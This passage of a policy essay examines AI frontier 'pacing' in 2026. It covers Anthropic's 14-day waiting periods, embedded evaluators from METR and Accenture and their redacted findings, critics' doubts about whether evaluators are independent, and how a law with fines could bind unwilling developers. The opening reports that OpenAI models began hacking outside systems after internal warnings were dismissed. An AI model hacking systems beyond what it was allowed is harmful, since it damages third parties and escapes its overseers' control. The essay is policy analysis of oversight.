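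Events at OpenAI gave a reason to doubt the second layer, because an internal team can find a problem and still fail to persuade its managers. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Whether evaluators make good motives unnecessary

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks it hardly matters, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and a slower race with rules modelled on its existing practices would suit it well. Karpf expects that Anthropic would revise the proposals if they got in its way. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Rod Trent writes that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but serves to keep competitors out.

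Amodei's rivals still endorsed the plan, which would be odd if it helped only Anthropic, although a post on X commits them to little. A proposal can also benefit its author and still be right. The better reply is that a leader's motives matter less if outsiders can see inside the company. Anthropic announced its first evaluators in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and wrote that they would make its accountability "more verifiable".

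Karpf doesn't think the plan will work without the state. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it, under threat of large fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply for their jobs, while evaluators who earn the same will owe their salaries to people with a stake in the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

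The choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, does little to answer him. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government money would be better but says neither exists yet. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in, or depend financially on, a company they evaluate, and Accenture looks like a doubtful choice by that standard.

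METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has provided the best evidence so far. In October, six of its staff began working inside Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can make them redact some sensitive findings.

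Both powers mattered within weeks. On 5 November METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

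*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows what the outsiders added. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In a private version of the same report, it admitted that it might plausibly have passed that mark. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the METR staff involved also judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. METR published these findings even though they were unwelcome, but readers still have to take them largely on trust, relying on METR instead of Amodei.

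An evaluator can tell the public that a company is going too fast but has no power to stop it. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Voluntary evaluation is therefore least useful for the developers who most need to be evaluated. For example, a founder who welcomed humanity's replacement could refuse to let METR in, or ask it to leave when it found a problem. Others could at least take the refusal as a warning, if enough other companies had accepted evaluators for it to stand out.

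### What the companies have done

In November Anthropic took two steps to slow its development of new models. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, far longer than Anthropic's 14.

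Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the slowdown Amodei offered in his second essay extremely small. In September, Häggström had compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop, and he compared Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After the second essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate.

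Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. The longer wait could also exceed the American lead over China, and Amodei would then have to choose between his speed limit and his rule about not falling behind.

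These steps do answer Sacks's dare, because Anthropic took them without a law requiring them and before its rivals did the same. It is less clear how much the company gave up. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Reuters. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think it had given up much.

OpenAI has signed the accord and promised to admit evaluators. Altman also put off selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay did not mean it would have less to spend on training. Anthropic, by contrast, went ahead with its own public share sale. Karpf had already taken its plans to go public as a sign that Amodei's worries came second to his ambitions.

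Some of the pressure to do more comes from inside the frontier laboratories, where employees have issued their own open letter. Coxon resigned from Anthropic only days before the September endorsements, and Trent notes that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied publicly that Coxon was right.

Staff can change a company's decisions by threatening to leave, as they did at OpenAI in 2023, but it is less certain that frightened employees make the whole industry more careful. Those who resign warn the public but leave the work to colleagues who worry less, and a company that wants to continue can hire people who don't worry at all.

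### How a law could bind a developer that refuses

A law does not need the developer's agreement, and it can deter someone who does not fear extinction but does fear fines, prison or losing the company. In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for such a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, admit embedded evaluators, obey a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and accept a broader duty to pace frontier development.

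Evaluators and penalties work much better together than apart. Suppose that breaking a waiting period is worth $2 billion to a company. If the company sees a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $20 billion to deter it. Evaluators who raised that chance to 80 per cent would reduce the necessary fine to $2.5 billion, which a court might impose. If no fine could deter the founder, the state could still shut down the data centre.

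Anthropic noted in September that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. If a law omitted those standards and let each company choose its own evaluator, an unwilling developer could look for a lenient one.

Such a developer would also benefit if the government had to prove that a model was dangerous before blocking it, because the developer would hold most of the evidence and the evidence would be hard to interpret. Even with access like an employee's, METR found that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. A judge would have less time and expertise than METR, and the developer's lawyers would argue for the interpretations in which the model was safe.

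A waiting period avoids much of this difficulty. To enforce it, the government has to show only that a company used a certain model for certain research before a certain date, not that the model was dangerous. The wait also covers work inside the company, where AI can speed up AI research long before the public sees a new model. Lawyers could still argue at length over the definitions. Anthropic's wait covers only models that advance the frontier, and if a law copied that wording, a reckless company could claim that it was just catching up. Safety research and capabilities research also overlap.

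In the November essay, Amodei wrote that in most areas a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they obeyed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees with both points and with Amodei's view that liability alone is not enough. It can discourage a company from releasing a model that might empty people's bank accounts, but it does little to prevent extinction.

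An American law could bind American developers that refuse to slow down, including any that signed nothing in September, but not developers in China. Congress would have to pass it and the president would have to enforce it, though politicians could support it without fearing extinction themselves. Berkowitz noticed in September that members of Congress had begun to see cracking down on AI as a way to win votes, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced systems illegal. Trump also left himself some room, since the accord contains a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". As of early December, though, Anthropic is operating under a speed limit that it chose, calls an experiment and can withdraw.
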